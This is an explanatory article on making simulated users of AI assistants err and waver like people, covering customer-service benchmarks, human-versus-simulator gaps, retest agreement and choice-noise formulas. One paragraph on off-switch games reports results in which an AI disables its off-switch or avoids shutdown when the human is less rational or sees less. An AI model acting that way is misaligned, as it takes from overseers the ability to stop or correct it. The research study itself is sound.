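# Making simulated users err and waver as people do

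## What simulated users are and how they differ from people

A simulated user is a program, now usually a language model, that plays the human in a conversation with an AI assistant. Early simulated users followed hand-written rules. Each had a goal and a list of pending actions, and took its next action from the list. Those built on language models can converse freely instead. Developers now routinely test and train assistants against simulated users because real people have to be paid and never repeat a conversation exactly.

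Balog and Zhai (2025), in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, set as the target an agent that can reproduce every action a specific user may take when doing a specific task with a specific system. Current simulators miss that target in a consistent direction. They tend to be better informed and more cooperative than real users, and to stay even-tempered throughout. Researchers have therefore begun to deliberately build errors and limits into them.

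### How a simulated user works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a test of customer-service assistants that several later studies reuse. The assistant works for an invented shop or airline, must follow a policy document, and can look up and change records in a database. A language model plays the customer.

Before the conversation starts, the designers write an instruction that only the simulated customer receives. In one example, the model plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money. Along with this goal, the instruction includes a persona, a description of the person to play: Mei is "in debt and sad today, but very brief."

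Each time the assistant sends a message, the program adds it to the transcript and gives the model the instruction and the whole conversation so far. The model then draws the customer's next message at random from likely continuations, so a second run of the same task reads differently. The program never shows the model the assistant's database lookups. When the model produces a stop signal, the program checks whether the database is in the one correct end state and whether the assistant's replies contained the figures the customer needed.

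*T1-Bench* (2026) defines the simulated user's next message as uᵢ = π(Φ, gᵢ, h), where Φ is a behaviour policy, gᵢ is the goal, h is the dialogue history and π is the model that turns these into text. To make the user imperfect, a designer has to change one of these four things. The policy in *T1-Bench* steers the user towards finishing the task efficiently, while the default persona in *MultiVerse* (2026) is "lazy, passive" and prefers silence when it is unclear whether to correct the assistant. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), fixed rules determine whether the user approves, declines or puts off a request, and the language model only words the answer.

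Testing is the most common use, and a cheap one: the customer's side of a *τ-bench* retail task cost about 23 cents in 2024. Training raises the stakes, since an assistant that practises on simulated people picks up habits that suit them. In *MIMESIS* (2026), assistants trained against a purpose-built simulator did better than assistants trained against the general-purpose model GPT-5.5, and they did so with all nine user models that had played no part in the training. (Those nine were models too, not people.)

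A third use is the study of deference, in which an assistant lets a human decide, or lets itself be stopped, instead of acting on its own judgment. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act at once, or it can announce its plan and give a human the chance to switch it off. Waiting is better if the robot is unsure what the human wants and the human is at least somewhat rational, because such a human stops bad plans more often than good ones. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that the robot never disables its off-switch when the human is fully rational, but does when the human is less than fully rational, unless the robot is uncertain. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an AI playing optimally sometimes avoids shutdown even when the human reasons perfectly but sees less than the AI does. Testing deference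 on a faultless simulated human therefore leaves out much of the problem.

### Five kinds of imperfection

Economists describe what a person wants with utility, a number for how much the person values an outcome. If a traveller would pay up to £40 extra to avoid a dawn flight, a later flight at £30 extra has the higher utility for her. A perfectly rational traveller always books the option with the highest utility. Real people have bounded rationality, which means they choose with limited information, memory, time and computation, so their choices can fall short of the best one. For example, a traveller with ten minutes before a meeting won't compare all sixty flights on her screen.

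People fall short in several ways, and one traveller can show them all. She makes a random error when she taps 7 June but means 8 June. She would probably get it right if asked again, and another traveller is as likely to tap 9 June. She shows bias when she picks a fare because the site shows a higher price crossed out beside it. Bias moves choices away from the best one in a predictable direction, so averaging over a thousand travellers does not remove it. She shows limited memory when she cannot recall her booking reference, and limited knowledge when she does not know that the cheapest fare allows no changes.

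Her wants can also cause trouble. She tells the assistant that only price matters, then sees that the cheapest route includes nine hours in a transit lounge and realizes that comfort matters too. Her first answer was sincere but wrong, because she didn't fully know what she wanted. Later her sister offers to pick her up on Friday, so she asks for Friday instead of Saturday. Both requests were correct when she made them, and this change of mind is on the list only because it looks like inconsistency from outside.

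The distinctions matter because each fault calls for different help. A confirmation screen will catch the wrong date, but it won't help with the crossed-out price, because she will happily confirm that fare. She needs to learn the fare rules, and she needs to see a few actual routes before she can say what she cares about. An assistant harms her if it treats the switch to Friday as a slip and holds her to Saturday. Two simulated travellers could therefore go wrong equally often and still be best served by quite different assistants.

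### What happens when people take the simulator's place

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the *τ-bench* protocol with 451 people in the United States. The participants read the same customer instructions that a simulator receives, talked to the same assistant as 31 simulators, and together covered each of the 165 tasks three times. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time, and the researchers call this an "easy mode."

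The transcripts show why simulated users are easier to help. In them, 29% of human messages were three words or shorter, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o, one of the simulators. "Please", "thanks" or "sorry" appeared in 15% of human messages and 49% of GPT-4o's. In one task, the customer returns an air purifier. When asked for a name and postcode, the human typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later answered "I am not sure" when the assistant asked which order it was. The human needed eight turns, while GPT-4o explained itself in full sentences and finished in three. But GPT-4o also hedged in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate, so making it less confident across the board would make it less like people.

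The human figures also have limits. Participants were role-playing, with no real purifier or money at stake. Zhou and colleagues also kept only conversations in which an automated judge found that the participant had followed the instructions with reasonable effort. In a check on 51 conversations, the judge rejected 6 of the 40 that a human reviewer had accepted. Careless customers are therefore probably scarce in the data, and the true gap may be wider. A lower success rate does not by itself show that a simulator is realistic. The assistant succeeded less often with four models built specifically to imitate users or human-like behaviour than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex role-play instructions.

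*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that tests with simulated customers understated an assistant's success rate on the hardest tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. The researchers ran each *τ-bench* retail task five times with GPT-4o as both assistant and customer, then picked 18 tasks, three for each possible score from no successes to five. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer. With American participants, the assistant succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks that had failed in every simulated run, and 39.0% of the time on those that had succeeded in three runs out of five.

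Part of the first finding may be due to chance. A task with a true success rate of 30.8% fails five times in a row about one time in six, so some tasks will have landed in the hardest group by chance. Chance less easily explains the shortfall on the moderate tasks. Simulated runs succeeded about 68% of the time across all retail tasks, so tasks that scored 60% at first should, if anything, have scored higher on a second try.

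There is also no single human level for a simulator to match. Among Americans, the assistant succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulator reflected the second group less accurately. Results also depend on which model simulates the user. When Seshadri and colleagues kept the assistant the same but replaced one user model with another, the assistant's success rate on the full set of retail tasks rose from 67.0% to 75.9%.

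### Why helpful models make easy users

Developers train assistant models to give complete, orderly and agreeable replies, and an instruction to play a customer does not undo that training. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having a simulated user ask a multiple-choice question, after which the assistant said it was unsure and asked the user for the answer. A person who had just asked the question would be unlikely to answer it. GPT-4o, playing the user, did so in about 61% of trials and the smaller GPT-4o-mini in about 20%, so the more capable assistant was the worse simulated user on this test. Models prompted to play users also rarely ended a conversation when the real person had, and they often followed the assistant to a new topic, whereas people steer conversations and can be stubborn about it.

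When Naous and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user with a model trained on people's own messages, the assistant's score on coding and mathematics problems fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. The choice of simulated user therefore greatly affects the score, but because no people worked through the same problems, we don't know which figure is closer to what the assistant would score with real users.

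Simulated users can also be more patient than people. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes a study that randomly assigned shoppers to a helpful assistant or a deliberately confusing one. People grew annoyed with the confusing assistant, but a simulator that worked from a prompt alone stayed polite. Simulated users can know too much as well, because a language model has read far more than the customer it plays. *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* (Balog and Zhai, 2025) calls this the "superuser" effect, in which the simulated person lacks ordinary biases, patterns of error and gaps in knowledge. For the same reason, a model asked to play a struggling schoolchild can turn in nearly perfect work.

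Some of the ease comes from the designers rather than the model. Yao and colleagues rewrote each *τ-bench* instruction until it allowed only one correct outcome, which makes grading quick and objective. It also gives every customer a settled and fully stated goal, which leaves little room for people who work out what they want along the way or change their minds. The people in the study by Zhou and colleagues worked from the same instructions, so even the human success rate of 63.6% is weak evidence about such customers.

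### How often, or when and why

Adding mistakes until the assistant succeeds as often with simulated users as with people could still leave differences in where and why it fails. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the assistant's success rate over 18 tasks was 50% with simulated users and 45.2% with Americans. The simulated rate was 50% by construction, because the study used equal numbers of tasks at each level of simulated success. Level by level, the two rates differed by 15 points on average, but these differences largely cancelled out because they ran in opposite directions. In hand-checked samples of 45 failed conversations each, the user caused the failure in 62% of the human cases and 40% of the simulated ones.

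Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, found the same thing using human conversations from the study by Zhou and colleagues. One simulator, which used personas extracted from real conversations, came within 5 percentage points of the human success rate but was off by 38 points on the share of failures that were the user's fault. The same language model with no persona was off by 9 points on the success rate but by only 8 on the user's share of failures.

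A simulated user that errs as often as people do, but not at the same points or for the same reasons, might be good enough for a developer who needs only an overall score. It would mislead a developer who wants to know what to fix in an assistant or when the assistant should defer to a person.

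## Measuring how inconsistent real people are

To make a simulated user err as people do, designers need to know how people err, and they can't learn that from one answer per person. A traveller who picks the later flight may prefer it or may have misread the price. The simplest remedy is to ask her again. Retest agreement is how often people give the same answer when asked the same question twice. It gives a first estimate of how much error to build in and, with a little more data, also shows where the errors occur.

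### Asking the same question twice

The gap between the two questions needs the most thought. Too short a gap lets the traveller remember and repeat her answer, which makes her look steadier than she is, while too long a gap gives her circumstances time to change, which makes her look more erratic than she is. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, waited only minutes, because their participants played about 150 similar games and could hardly have told them apart. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, repeated vivid problems that people might well remember. They waited at least two weeks, as in an earlier retest of 1,052 Americans.

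It also helps to keep the repetition secret and to put other questions in between. In *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, Adamo and Coricelli ended their experiment with a memory test, asking participants to recall the gambles they had seen. The question itself should stay the same. Some problems in *Twin-2K-500* come in two versions, for instance one worded as a gain and one as a loss. Toubia and colleagues gave each person the same version both times, which kept reactions to the wording from looking like inconsistency.

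Researchers can separate error from real change by asking the same question three times at unequal intervals. Random slips lower agreement by the same amount whatever the interval, while changes of mind build up over time. Suppose 80% of answers to a yes/no question match after an hour and 74% after a month. If a share c of people changed their preference during the month, agreement after a month is 0.80(1 − c) + 0.20c, which equals 0.74 when c is 0.10. So about one person in ten changed their mind, provided memory did not inflate the one-hour figure. Researchers can also ask people why they switched.

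### How often people give the same answer

*Twin-2K-500* is a public dataset for testing models that imitate particular people. Toubia and colleagues asked a sample of Americans 500 questions over three rounds in early 2025, then repeated 88 of the questions in a fourth. The repeated questions formed 17 tasks: 16 experiments on biases in judgment, and a pricing study in which people said whether they would buy each of 40 products at a given price. For the 2,058 people who completed all four rounds, retest accuracy averaged 81.72% across the tasks.

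That figure includes partial credit for close answers, so it is not the share of identical answers. On yes/no questions, an answer scored 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. On scales, the score was 1 minus the distance between the two answers divided by the scale's range, so a person who moved from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale scored 83%. The figure may also slightly overstate how consistent people are, because about 18% of those who completed the first round had dropped out by the end, and they may well have been less careful.

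A further problem is that any two strangers will agree closely on a question if nearly everyone answers it 6 or 7. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, removed this effect by subtracting the average answer to each question, leaving only each person's departure from the average. They used 49 questions with ordered scales, which people had answered twice, a median of about four weeks apart. Of the variance in these departures, 61.2% was stable and 38.8% was not. If the unstable part is independent on the two occasions, the correlation between first and second departures should be about 0.61. The unstable part includes changes of mind between the two occasions, so random error accounts for at most 38.8% of the variance.

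Other researchers have retested people on the choices they find hardest. Attema, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2018), in *Ambiguity preferences for health*, asked 65 students in Rotterdam to imagine they had 50 years to live and to choose between two drugs that could lengthen or shorten that time. After each answer, a program adjusted the drugs to approach the point where the student would find them equally good. Most students were near that point by the third choice, which the program repeated in 12 of the tasks. Students chose the same drug again 76% of the time.

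Aydogan and Gao (2020), in *Experience and rationality under risk*, used a similar procedure with gambles for money, a few of which they played out for real. Each of 89 students repeated one choice from the last step of the series, and 70.8% chose the same gamble again. With a single repeat per student, the margin of error is about nine points, so this result does not really conflict with the 76%. Aydogan and Gao note that reversal rates of up to a third are common in such experiments.

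The students' underlying preferences were steadier than their choices. When Attema and colleagues measured one of the balance points a second time from scratch, the two sets of values had a rank correlation above 0.9. Part of that correlation reflects lasting differences between students, but the changes for individual students also centred on zero. A simulated user could reproduce this pattern if its preferences stayed fixed and noise affected only its choices.

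This doesn't apply to questions that are merely similar. Wong and Cheng (2013), in *Predictable or Not?*, offered 105 people in Hong Kong two choices between a safe and a risky gain, and only 55% took the same kind of option both times. But the 55% doesn't measure error, because the amounts and odds differed between the two choices, and a person could sensibly take the safe option in one and the risky option in the other.

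### From agreement to an error rate

Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of which matches the person's preference, and that she gives the other one by mistake with probability e each time. Her two answers agree if both are right, which has probability (1 − e)², or if both are wrong, which has probability e². Retest agreement A is therefore

A = (1 − e)² + e²

and solving for the smaller value of e gives

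e = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2.

For the 76% agreement among Attema's students, √0.52 is about 0.72, so the error rate e is about 0.14. For the 70.8% in Aydogan and Gao's experiment, e is about 0.18. The error rate is well below the reversal rate because a slip on just one of the two occasions produces a reversal. A designer who took 24% reversals to mean a 24% error rate would build a simulated user that agrees with itself only 64% of the time.

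The conversion assumes that there are exactly two possible answers, so it can't be used on the 81.72% from *Twin-2K-500*. It also assumes that the person's preference doesn't change between the two occasions. If it does, e will come out too high. The two errors must also be independent. If the person remembers a mistaken answer and repeats it, e will come out too low. Bias breaks independence too, since a traveller who is misled by the crossed-out price both times looks perfectly consistent, so e measures only the errors that vary between occasions.

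The formula also assumes that everyone is equally error-prone, which is hard to believe. Suppose 52% of people never err and the other 48% answer by coin toss every time. The coin-tossers agree with themselves half the time, so overall agreement is 52% + 24%, or 76% again. (Agreement would also be 76% if 24% of people switched every time and the rest never did.) But the average error rate with the coin-tossers is 0.24, not 0.14. If error rates vary between people or questions, the true average is higher than the formula gives, so 0.14 is best read as a minimum.

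Researchers can tell these populations apart by counting each person's reversals. If everyone had an error rate of 0.14, fewer than 4% of people would make 12 repeated choices without a reversal. In the population with coin-tossers, about 52% would. An assistant would also need to treat the two populations differently. Double-checking close decisions with everyone could help the first population, but in the second it would annoy half of the users without helping them.

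There is some evidence that people differ in how consistently they choose. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022), an overview of experiments on repeated choice, describes one in which participants made each of several choices 20 times. Some tended to vary their answers to the same problem, and did so across very different kinds of problem, while others picked the same option all 20 times. The participants knew they were repeating the choices, so the result is weaker evidence about slips.

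### Where people reverse themselves

Inconsistency varies at least as much between questions as between people. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, gave 80 students ten choices between lotteries and repeated each one without warning, with other questions in between. Over three identical repeats, 90% of the students changed at least one answer. Nearly all the changes came on the four questions that had no obvious winner. One of these offered equal chances of 13, 30, 51 or 81 tokens against equal chances of 19, 32, 38 or 86, which are worth the same on average. Between 39% and 51% of students varied their answer on each of those four questions, compared with at most 6% on any of the other six. A simulated user that errs with the same probability on every choice would not show this pattern.

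In an experiment reported in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (2025), Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues found that people reversed their choices more often the closer the two lotteries were in value to them personally. They used 57 pairs of lotteries, most with intermediate differences in value. They estimated each person's preferences from 20 pairs and looked at reversals on the other 37. Because the estimates and the reversals came from different choices, this is good evidence that reversals cluster near indifference. Agranov and Ortoleva had not thought that closeness in value explained reversals, because once they had sorted their questions into hard and easy, the remaining differences in value predicted little about who would reverse. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues pointed out that the hard questions all had very small differences in value and the easy ones large differences, with nothing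 in between, so sorting the questions had already separated them by closeness.

But people are sometimes inconsistent even on obvious choices. When Adamo and Coricelli repeated the 2015 design, 24% of participants varied their answer at least once on questions where one lottery was plainly better than the other, compared with 6% in the original experiment. A realistic simulated user therefore probably needs a small chance of error even on easy choices, and that chance will depend on how attentive the people being simulated are.

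People also give signs that they may change an answer. In *Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions*, Koriat, Undorf and colleagues (2020) asked 57 people whether each of 132 statements was true of them, such as that they hate to change plans at the last minute. Participants answered the full list five times over two sessions at least two days apart, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. They repeated their first answer 83% of the time. They knew the statements would come back, so memory may have raised that figure.

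Confidence averaged 78 on statements that a person answered the same way all five times and 65 on the rest. All 57 participants were more confident on the statements they answered consistently. They also answered those statements faster, in 2.9 seconds on average compared with 3.3. When people's answers to a statement varied, they were less confident when they gave their less usual answer. Confidence and speed on the first answer predicted whether a person would repeat it later.

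Koriat explains this with the self-consistency model, in which people call to mind a few considerations from a larger pool rather than looking up a stored answer. They choose the side that most of these considerations favour, and feel more confident the more the considerations agree. If 70% of the considerations in someone's pool favour "true" and she draws five at random, she will answer "true" about 84% of the time. If 90% favour "true", she will do so about 99% of the time. Reversals are therefore common when her considerations are mixed, which is also when she feels unsure.

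People tend to be more confident in answers they will repeat, but those answers may still be wrong. Koriat and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which, on questions that most people get wrong, people were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. An assistant can therefore use hesitation to spot answers the user may soon change, but not to spot misconceptions. A simulated user that errs at random and always sounds equally confident gives the assistant no such cue. Training with it could teach an assistant to ignore hesitation, one of the few signals that real users provide.

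### Errors that come back

An agreement rate alone cannot show whether errors are independent, because a repeated mistake looks the same as a settled preference. Wang and Wilson used a task in which they could identify the mistakes separately. Participants chose between two slot machines. In each game, a program made them play four set rounds and then let them choose freely, so the researchers controlled exactly what they knew about the machines before their first free choice. Several minutes later, the same game came up again with the same four payouts. Of the 80 students who took part, the researchers analysed the 65 who had clearly learned to find the better machine. Participants played about 65 such pairs of games on average.

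When a student had seen each machine twice, the payouts showed which one looked better, and the researchers could count how often students chose the other. Call that probability p. If fresh randomness caused all of these choices, the two plays of a game would differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is just 1 minus the agreement formula with p in place of e. With p at 0.25, for example, 37.5% of pairs would differ. If instead something about the particular game drew the student to the worse-looking machine, she would choose it both times and the plays would never differ. (In the actual analysis Wang and Wilson calculated p separately for each size of payout difference, since close games produce more of these choices.)

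The actual rate of reversals lay between the two predictions. Students reversed themselves often, but less often than they would have if their errors were independent, so they repeated some of their errors when they played the same game again. Wang and Wilson then fitted a model with two kinds of noise, one that stays the same when a game repeats and one that is drawn anew each time. They estimated that the game itself accounted for about 14% of the variability, with a 95% interval from 5% to 29%.

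The remaining 86% is an upper limit on true randomness, because it also includes the effects of anything that differed between the two plays, such as where the student looked or what she remembered from the game before. When Wang and Wilson tried their method on artificial data with known amounts of each kind of noise, it underestimated the recurring kind by about a third. The percentages come from slot-machine games and may be quite different for someone booking a flight.

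Most simulators that make random mistakes draw new ones on every run, so the same simulated person goes wrong in a different place each time they meet the same confusing screen. Real people repeat some of their mistakes. A designer could imitate this by fixing some errors in advance for each user and situation and leaving the rest to chance.

The students also reversed themselves more often in games with six free choices ahead of them than in games with only one. Trying the worse-looking machine can teach a player something useful if there is time to act on it, so some apparent errors are exploration. A traveller who asks about a second hotel after praising the first may just be looking around.

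### Changing an answer on purpose

So far a reversal has counted as a mistake unless the person's preference changed or she was exploring. In the second half of their 2015 experiment, Agranov and Ortoleva asked students seven of the questions three times in a row and told them about the repetition in advance. The students were very unlikely to have forgotten their answers or changed their preferences between repetitions. Even so, 71% of them gave different answers to the same question at least once, again almost only on the hard questions. They were paid for only one randomly drawn round of the experiment, so they could not collect winnings from both lotteries by changing their answers.

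In a questionnaire afterwards, 79% of the participants who had varied their answers said they did so intentionally, and they typically talked about hedging or spreading risk. Students could also pay one token (five cents) to have a coin flip decide between two lotteries, and 29% did so at least once. Raising the stakes tenfold on one question made little difference, as half of the participants still varied their answers.

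People do this outside the laboratory too. The 2022 overview by Agranov and Ortoleva describes applicants to German universities who had to submit several rankings at the same time, knowing that only one, picked at random, would count. Of these applicants, 14% submitted rankings that contradicted each other for no strategic reason.

It is less clear whether deliberate variety also explains reversals when the repeats are far apart and unannounced. Agranov and Ortoleva thought so, because 61% of their students varied their answers under both conditions. But when Alós-Ferrer and colleagues let people state openly how they wanted to mix two lotteries, the stated mixes did not match how often the same people picked each lottery over unannounced repeats. Both kinds of mixing were more common when people were nearly indifferent between the lotteries, which could explain why they tend to occur together.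 In another experiment by the same team, participants bought a coin flip only 4.5% of the time, and 165 of 221 never did.

Adamo and Coricelli looked for the difference in hand movements by recording how far the mouse strayed from a straight line on its way to the chosen lottery, a common sign of indecision. When questions came three times in a row, the path was much straighter after the first choice, as if people were carrying out a plan. When the repeats were far apart, the path strayed just as much each time. Adamo and Coricelli take this as a sign that people balance their choices over time, but it would also fit people who decide afresh each time.

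When people change their choice on a repeated question, noise near indifference seems the better explanation if the repeat was unannounced, and deliberate hedging if the repeats came in a row. Designers should therefore take their error rates from unannounced repeats. Using repeats in a row would count deliberate hedging as error, and an assistant trained on the resulting simulated users could learn to "correct" people who meant what they chose.

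## Choosing a formula for errors

A designer needs a formula that turns a traveller's preferences into the probability of each choice, because an error rate of 14% doesn't specify which choices to get wrong. Three formulas are in common use: the tremble, Boltzmann choice and random preference. They can produce the same overall error rate but distribute the errors differently across choices. Wilcox compared five such formulas in *Stochastic models for binary discrete choice under risk* (2008) and found that, for predicting what people will choose, the formula for noise may matter even more than the theory of preference behind it.

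### Three formulas

The tremble is the simplest formula. A person has one fixed preference order and follows it with probability 1 − ε. With probability ε she picks the other option, as if her hand had slipped, and ε is the same for easy and hard choices. *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories* (Harless and Camerer, 1994) used a constant error rate to compare theories of risky choice on 23 data sets. Without an allowance for error, a single contrary answer would refute any of those theories.

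Boltzmann choice belongs to a family of formulas that add noise to utility. The idea goes back to Gustav Fechner, who studied in the nineteenth century how people compare sensations such as the heaviness of two weights. People confuse similar weights far more often than different ones. In 1994 the economists John Hey and Chris Orme applied the same idea to gambles. In their version, a person picks L over R when U(L) − U(R) plus a random amount is above zero, where U is utility and the random amount comes from a bell curve centred on zero. The probability of picking L then depends only on the gap in utility:

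P(L over R) = F(U(L) − U(R)),

where F rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ when the gap is zero. Boltzmann choice uses a particular F, the logistic curve:

P(L over R) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U(L) − U(R)))).

This is the same as choosing each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its utility). The rationality parameter β sets how reliable the person is. At 0 she picks each option with equal probability, and as β grows she comes closer to never erring. The psychologist Duncan Luce reached an equivalent formula in 1959 by taking the choice probabilities as basic, with no fixed preference behind them.

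In a random preference model, the person's wants vary and her execution is perfect. She has several preference orders, draws one on each occasion and follows it exactly, so

P(L over R) = the total probability of the orders that rank L above R.

A traveller who puts price first on 70% of occasions and comfort first on 30% will take the cheap flight with the long layover 70% of the time. Every choice matches her priority on that occasion, so none is a mistake. The other 30% look like errors only to someone who assumes she always puts price first.

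### Close calls and clear calls

Suppose a traveller with β = 1 faces three choices between flights, where the better flight has a utility advantage of 0.2, 2 and 4 respectively. The table compares her with a traveller who has a 10% tremble. Repeat agreement is (1 − e)² + e², where e is the error rate for that choice.

| Utility gap | Boltzmann errors | Boltzmann repeat agreement | Tremble errors | Tremble repeat agreement |
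|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 50.5% | 10% | 82% |
| 2 | 12% | 79% | 10% | 82% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 96.5% | 10% | 82% |

This difference disappears in averages. Over all three choices, the Boltzmann traveller errs 19.6% of the time and agrees with herself 75.3% of the time. A designer who saw only the 75.3% and assumed a tremble would calculate an error rate of 14.4%. The simulated user would then make far too few errors on the close choice and eight times as many as the traveller on the clear one.

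Researchers can tell the two formulas apart by repeating choices where the gap is very large or very small. About 40 repeats at a gap of 4 give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 96.5% and 82% agreement at the 5% significance level, and about 14 repeats are enough at a gap of 0.2. At a gap of 2, where the formulas give nearly the same result, the same test needs more than 1,300 repeats. Researchers also have to estimate the gaps from other choices, because otherwise they will be using the reversals they want to explain to sort choices into close and clear.

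The 2015 experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva is evidence against using a single tremble, or error rate, for every question. Nearly all the changes in students' answers over three repeats of a question came on the hard questions. If every student had a 10% error rate, 27% of them would vary their answer on any question, hard or easy. To match the students' answers, a model would need an error rate of 15% to 22% on the hard questions and about 2% or less on the easy ones.

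But no single formula suits everyone. Carbone and Hey (1999), in *Which Error Story is Best?*, used the answers of 80 people who had made the same 100 choices between gambles twice, several days apart. They fitted nine theories of preference to each person's answers, once with a constant error rate and once with noise added to utility. The constant rate generally fitted better, but added noise was clearly better for many people. For one participant, eight of the nine best fits used added noise, while for two others all nine used the constant rate.

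The constant rate's good results are hard to reconcile with reversals that cluster near indifference. Carbone and Hey estimated preferences and errors from the same answers, so a wrong theory of preference could have distorted their estimates of the errors. Yukalov (2021), in *A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox*, also cites two studies in which a tremble alone failed to explain experimental data. Boltzmann choice is therefore the better default, but a designer who has repeated answers from each person can fit both formulas and give different simulated users different formulas.

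### Plainly inferior options

Boltzmann choice produces far too many errors when one option is slightly but obviously worse. Suppose a website lists the same seat on the same flight at £100 and at £101, and £1 is worth 0.1 units of utility. A simulated traveller with β = 1 pays the extra pound 47.5% of the time. Hardly any real traveller would, because the comparison is easy.

The same thing happens with gambles. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, point out that if each gamble gets independent noise, a person can choose the one that is worse in every respect. This cannot happen if she draws a utility function at random and applies it to both gambles, since every function she might draw ranks the better gamble higher. A traveller modelled with random preferences would likewise always pay £100.

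Real people occasionally slip even on obvious choices, so a simulated user who never did would be too perfect. Sung and Wincelberg note in *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) that economists who use random preference models often add a small chance of error, called a tremble, to account for these slips.

Boltzmann choice can be repaired by making the noise depend on how hard the options are to compare:

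P(L over R) = F([U(L) − U(R)] / σ(L, R)).

Here σ would be small for two identical seats at different prices and large for two flights that differ in price, length, airline and airport. But if σ can take any value for any pair, the formula predicts only that people choose the option they prefer more than half the time, which is nearly useless to a designer. A designer should therefore fix a rule for σ in advance, such as one based on how many features differ.

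Adding a tremble to this formula accounts for slips on easy choices. If p is the error rate before the tremble and ε is the chance of a slip, the new error rate is ε + (1 − 2ε)p, because a slip can also turn a wrong choice into a right one. With ε at 2%, errors at a utility gap of 4 rise from 1.8% to 3.7%, while errors at a gap of 0.2 stay at about 45%. The formula with a tremble seems the most sensible starting point for most simulated users.

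### The simulated teachers of *B-Pref*

Robotics researchers have used several of these formulas together for years. In their experiments, a teacher watches two short clips of a robot's movements and picks the better one, and a learning program estimates from many such choices what the teacher wants. Human teachers are slow, so *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replaces them with a program called SimTeacher. SimTeacher has the true reward for every moment of each clip, which the learning program never receives. For each pair of clips, it works as follows.

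1. If neither clip's total reward reaches a skip threshold, SimTeacher discards the question, as a person might when both clips are useless.
2. If the two totals differ by less than an equal threshold, it answers that the clips are equally good.
3. Otherwise it draws the preferred clip by Boltzmann choice with parameter β. In this step, the reward at moment t of a clip with H moments has weight γ^(H − t), so a γ below 1 makes the teacher short-sighted and the end of the clip counts most.
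4. With probability ε, it reverses the answer.

An ideal teacher has infinite β, γ = 1, ε = 0 and both thresholds at zero. Lee and colleagues made five imperfect teachers by changing one setting at a time. One has β = 1 and is a pure Boltzmann chooser. Another has ε = 0.1, which gives it a 10% tremble. The short-sighted teacher has γ = 0.9, so in a clip of 50 moments the last seven carry more than half the weight. The fourth teacher uses the skip threshold and the fifth uses the equal threshold. In each case the threshold is 10% of the average reward the robot currently earns over a stretch as long as a clip, so it rises as the robot improves.

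Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods on two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods learned fairly well from the ideal teacher and from the ones that skipped questions or declared ties. On the harder walking task, skips and ties worked better than perfect answers. Both methods often did poorly with the Boltzmann and tremble teachers, which sometimes give wrong answers. Uncertainty did little harm when the teacher could skip or declare a tie, but it led to wrong answers when the teacher had to choose.

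SimTeacher, however, expresses uncertainty more reliably than people do. It applies its thresholds to the true totals before adding any noise, so it always detects a close call. People tend to feel less sure of answers they will later change, but far less consistently. If a designer turns on both the equal threshold and Boltzmann choice, the threshold removes the close comparisons on which Boltzmann choice makes most of its errors.

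The settings also need care, because Lee and colleagues chose the values themselves rather than measuring them in people. Since rewards come on different scales, they adjusted the thresholds to each task, but they kept β at 1 throughout. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten, so their Boltzmann teacher may be nearly random in one task and nearly perfect in another. They tested each fault alone, which showed its separate effect but not what happens when a teacher is both short-sighted and careless. They acknowledge that perhaps no single fault matches real human behaviour, and their program allows combinations.

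Researchers still test learning methods this way. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to press a button. With a Boltzmann teacher, an existing learning method succeeded 71.8% of the time. With a teacher that reversed 10% of its answers, another existing method succeeded 16.0% of the time, and with 15% reversed, only 2.3%. Because the methods differed and the Boltzmann training run was shorter, these results don't show that Boltzmann errors are less harmful. But the drop from 16.0% to 2.3% shows how much the outcome can depend on the error rate the designer picks.

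Cao and colleagues' own method starts from a rough guess at the reward. With a hand-written guess, it reached 98.8% when 10% of answers were reversed and 46.0% when 15% were. In a test on another task, in which five volunteers gave 400 answers, it again learned faster than the existing method. But the volunteers saw each clip's total reward on the screen as a guide, which probably prevented many of the errors that people would otherwise make.

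### When noise passes for preference

Designers who set β from human data cannot observe it separately, because choices reveal only β multiplied by the utility gap. A traveller with β = 2 and a gap of 1 behaves exactly like one with β = 1 and a gap of 2. Someone who cares a lot but chooses carelessly looks the same as someone who cares little but chooses carefully. To tell them apart, a designer has to assume something about the shape of utility, and a wrong assumption can do more harm than one might expect.

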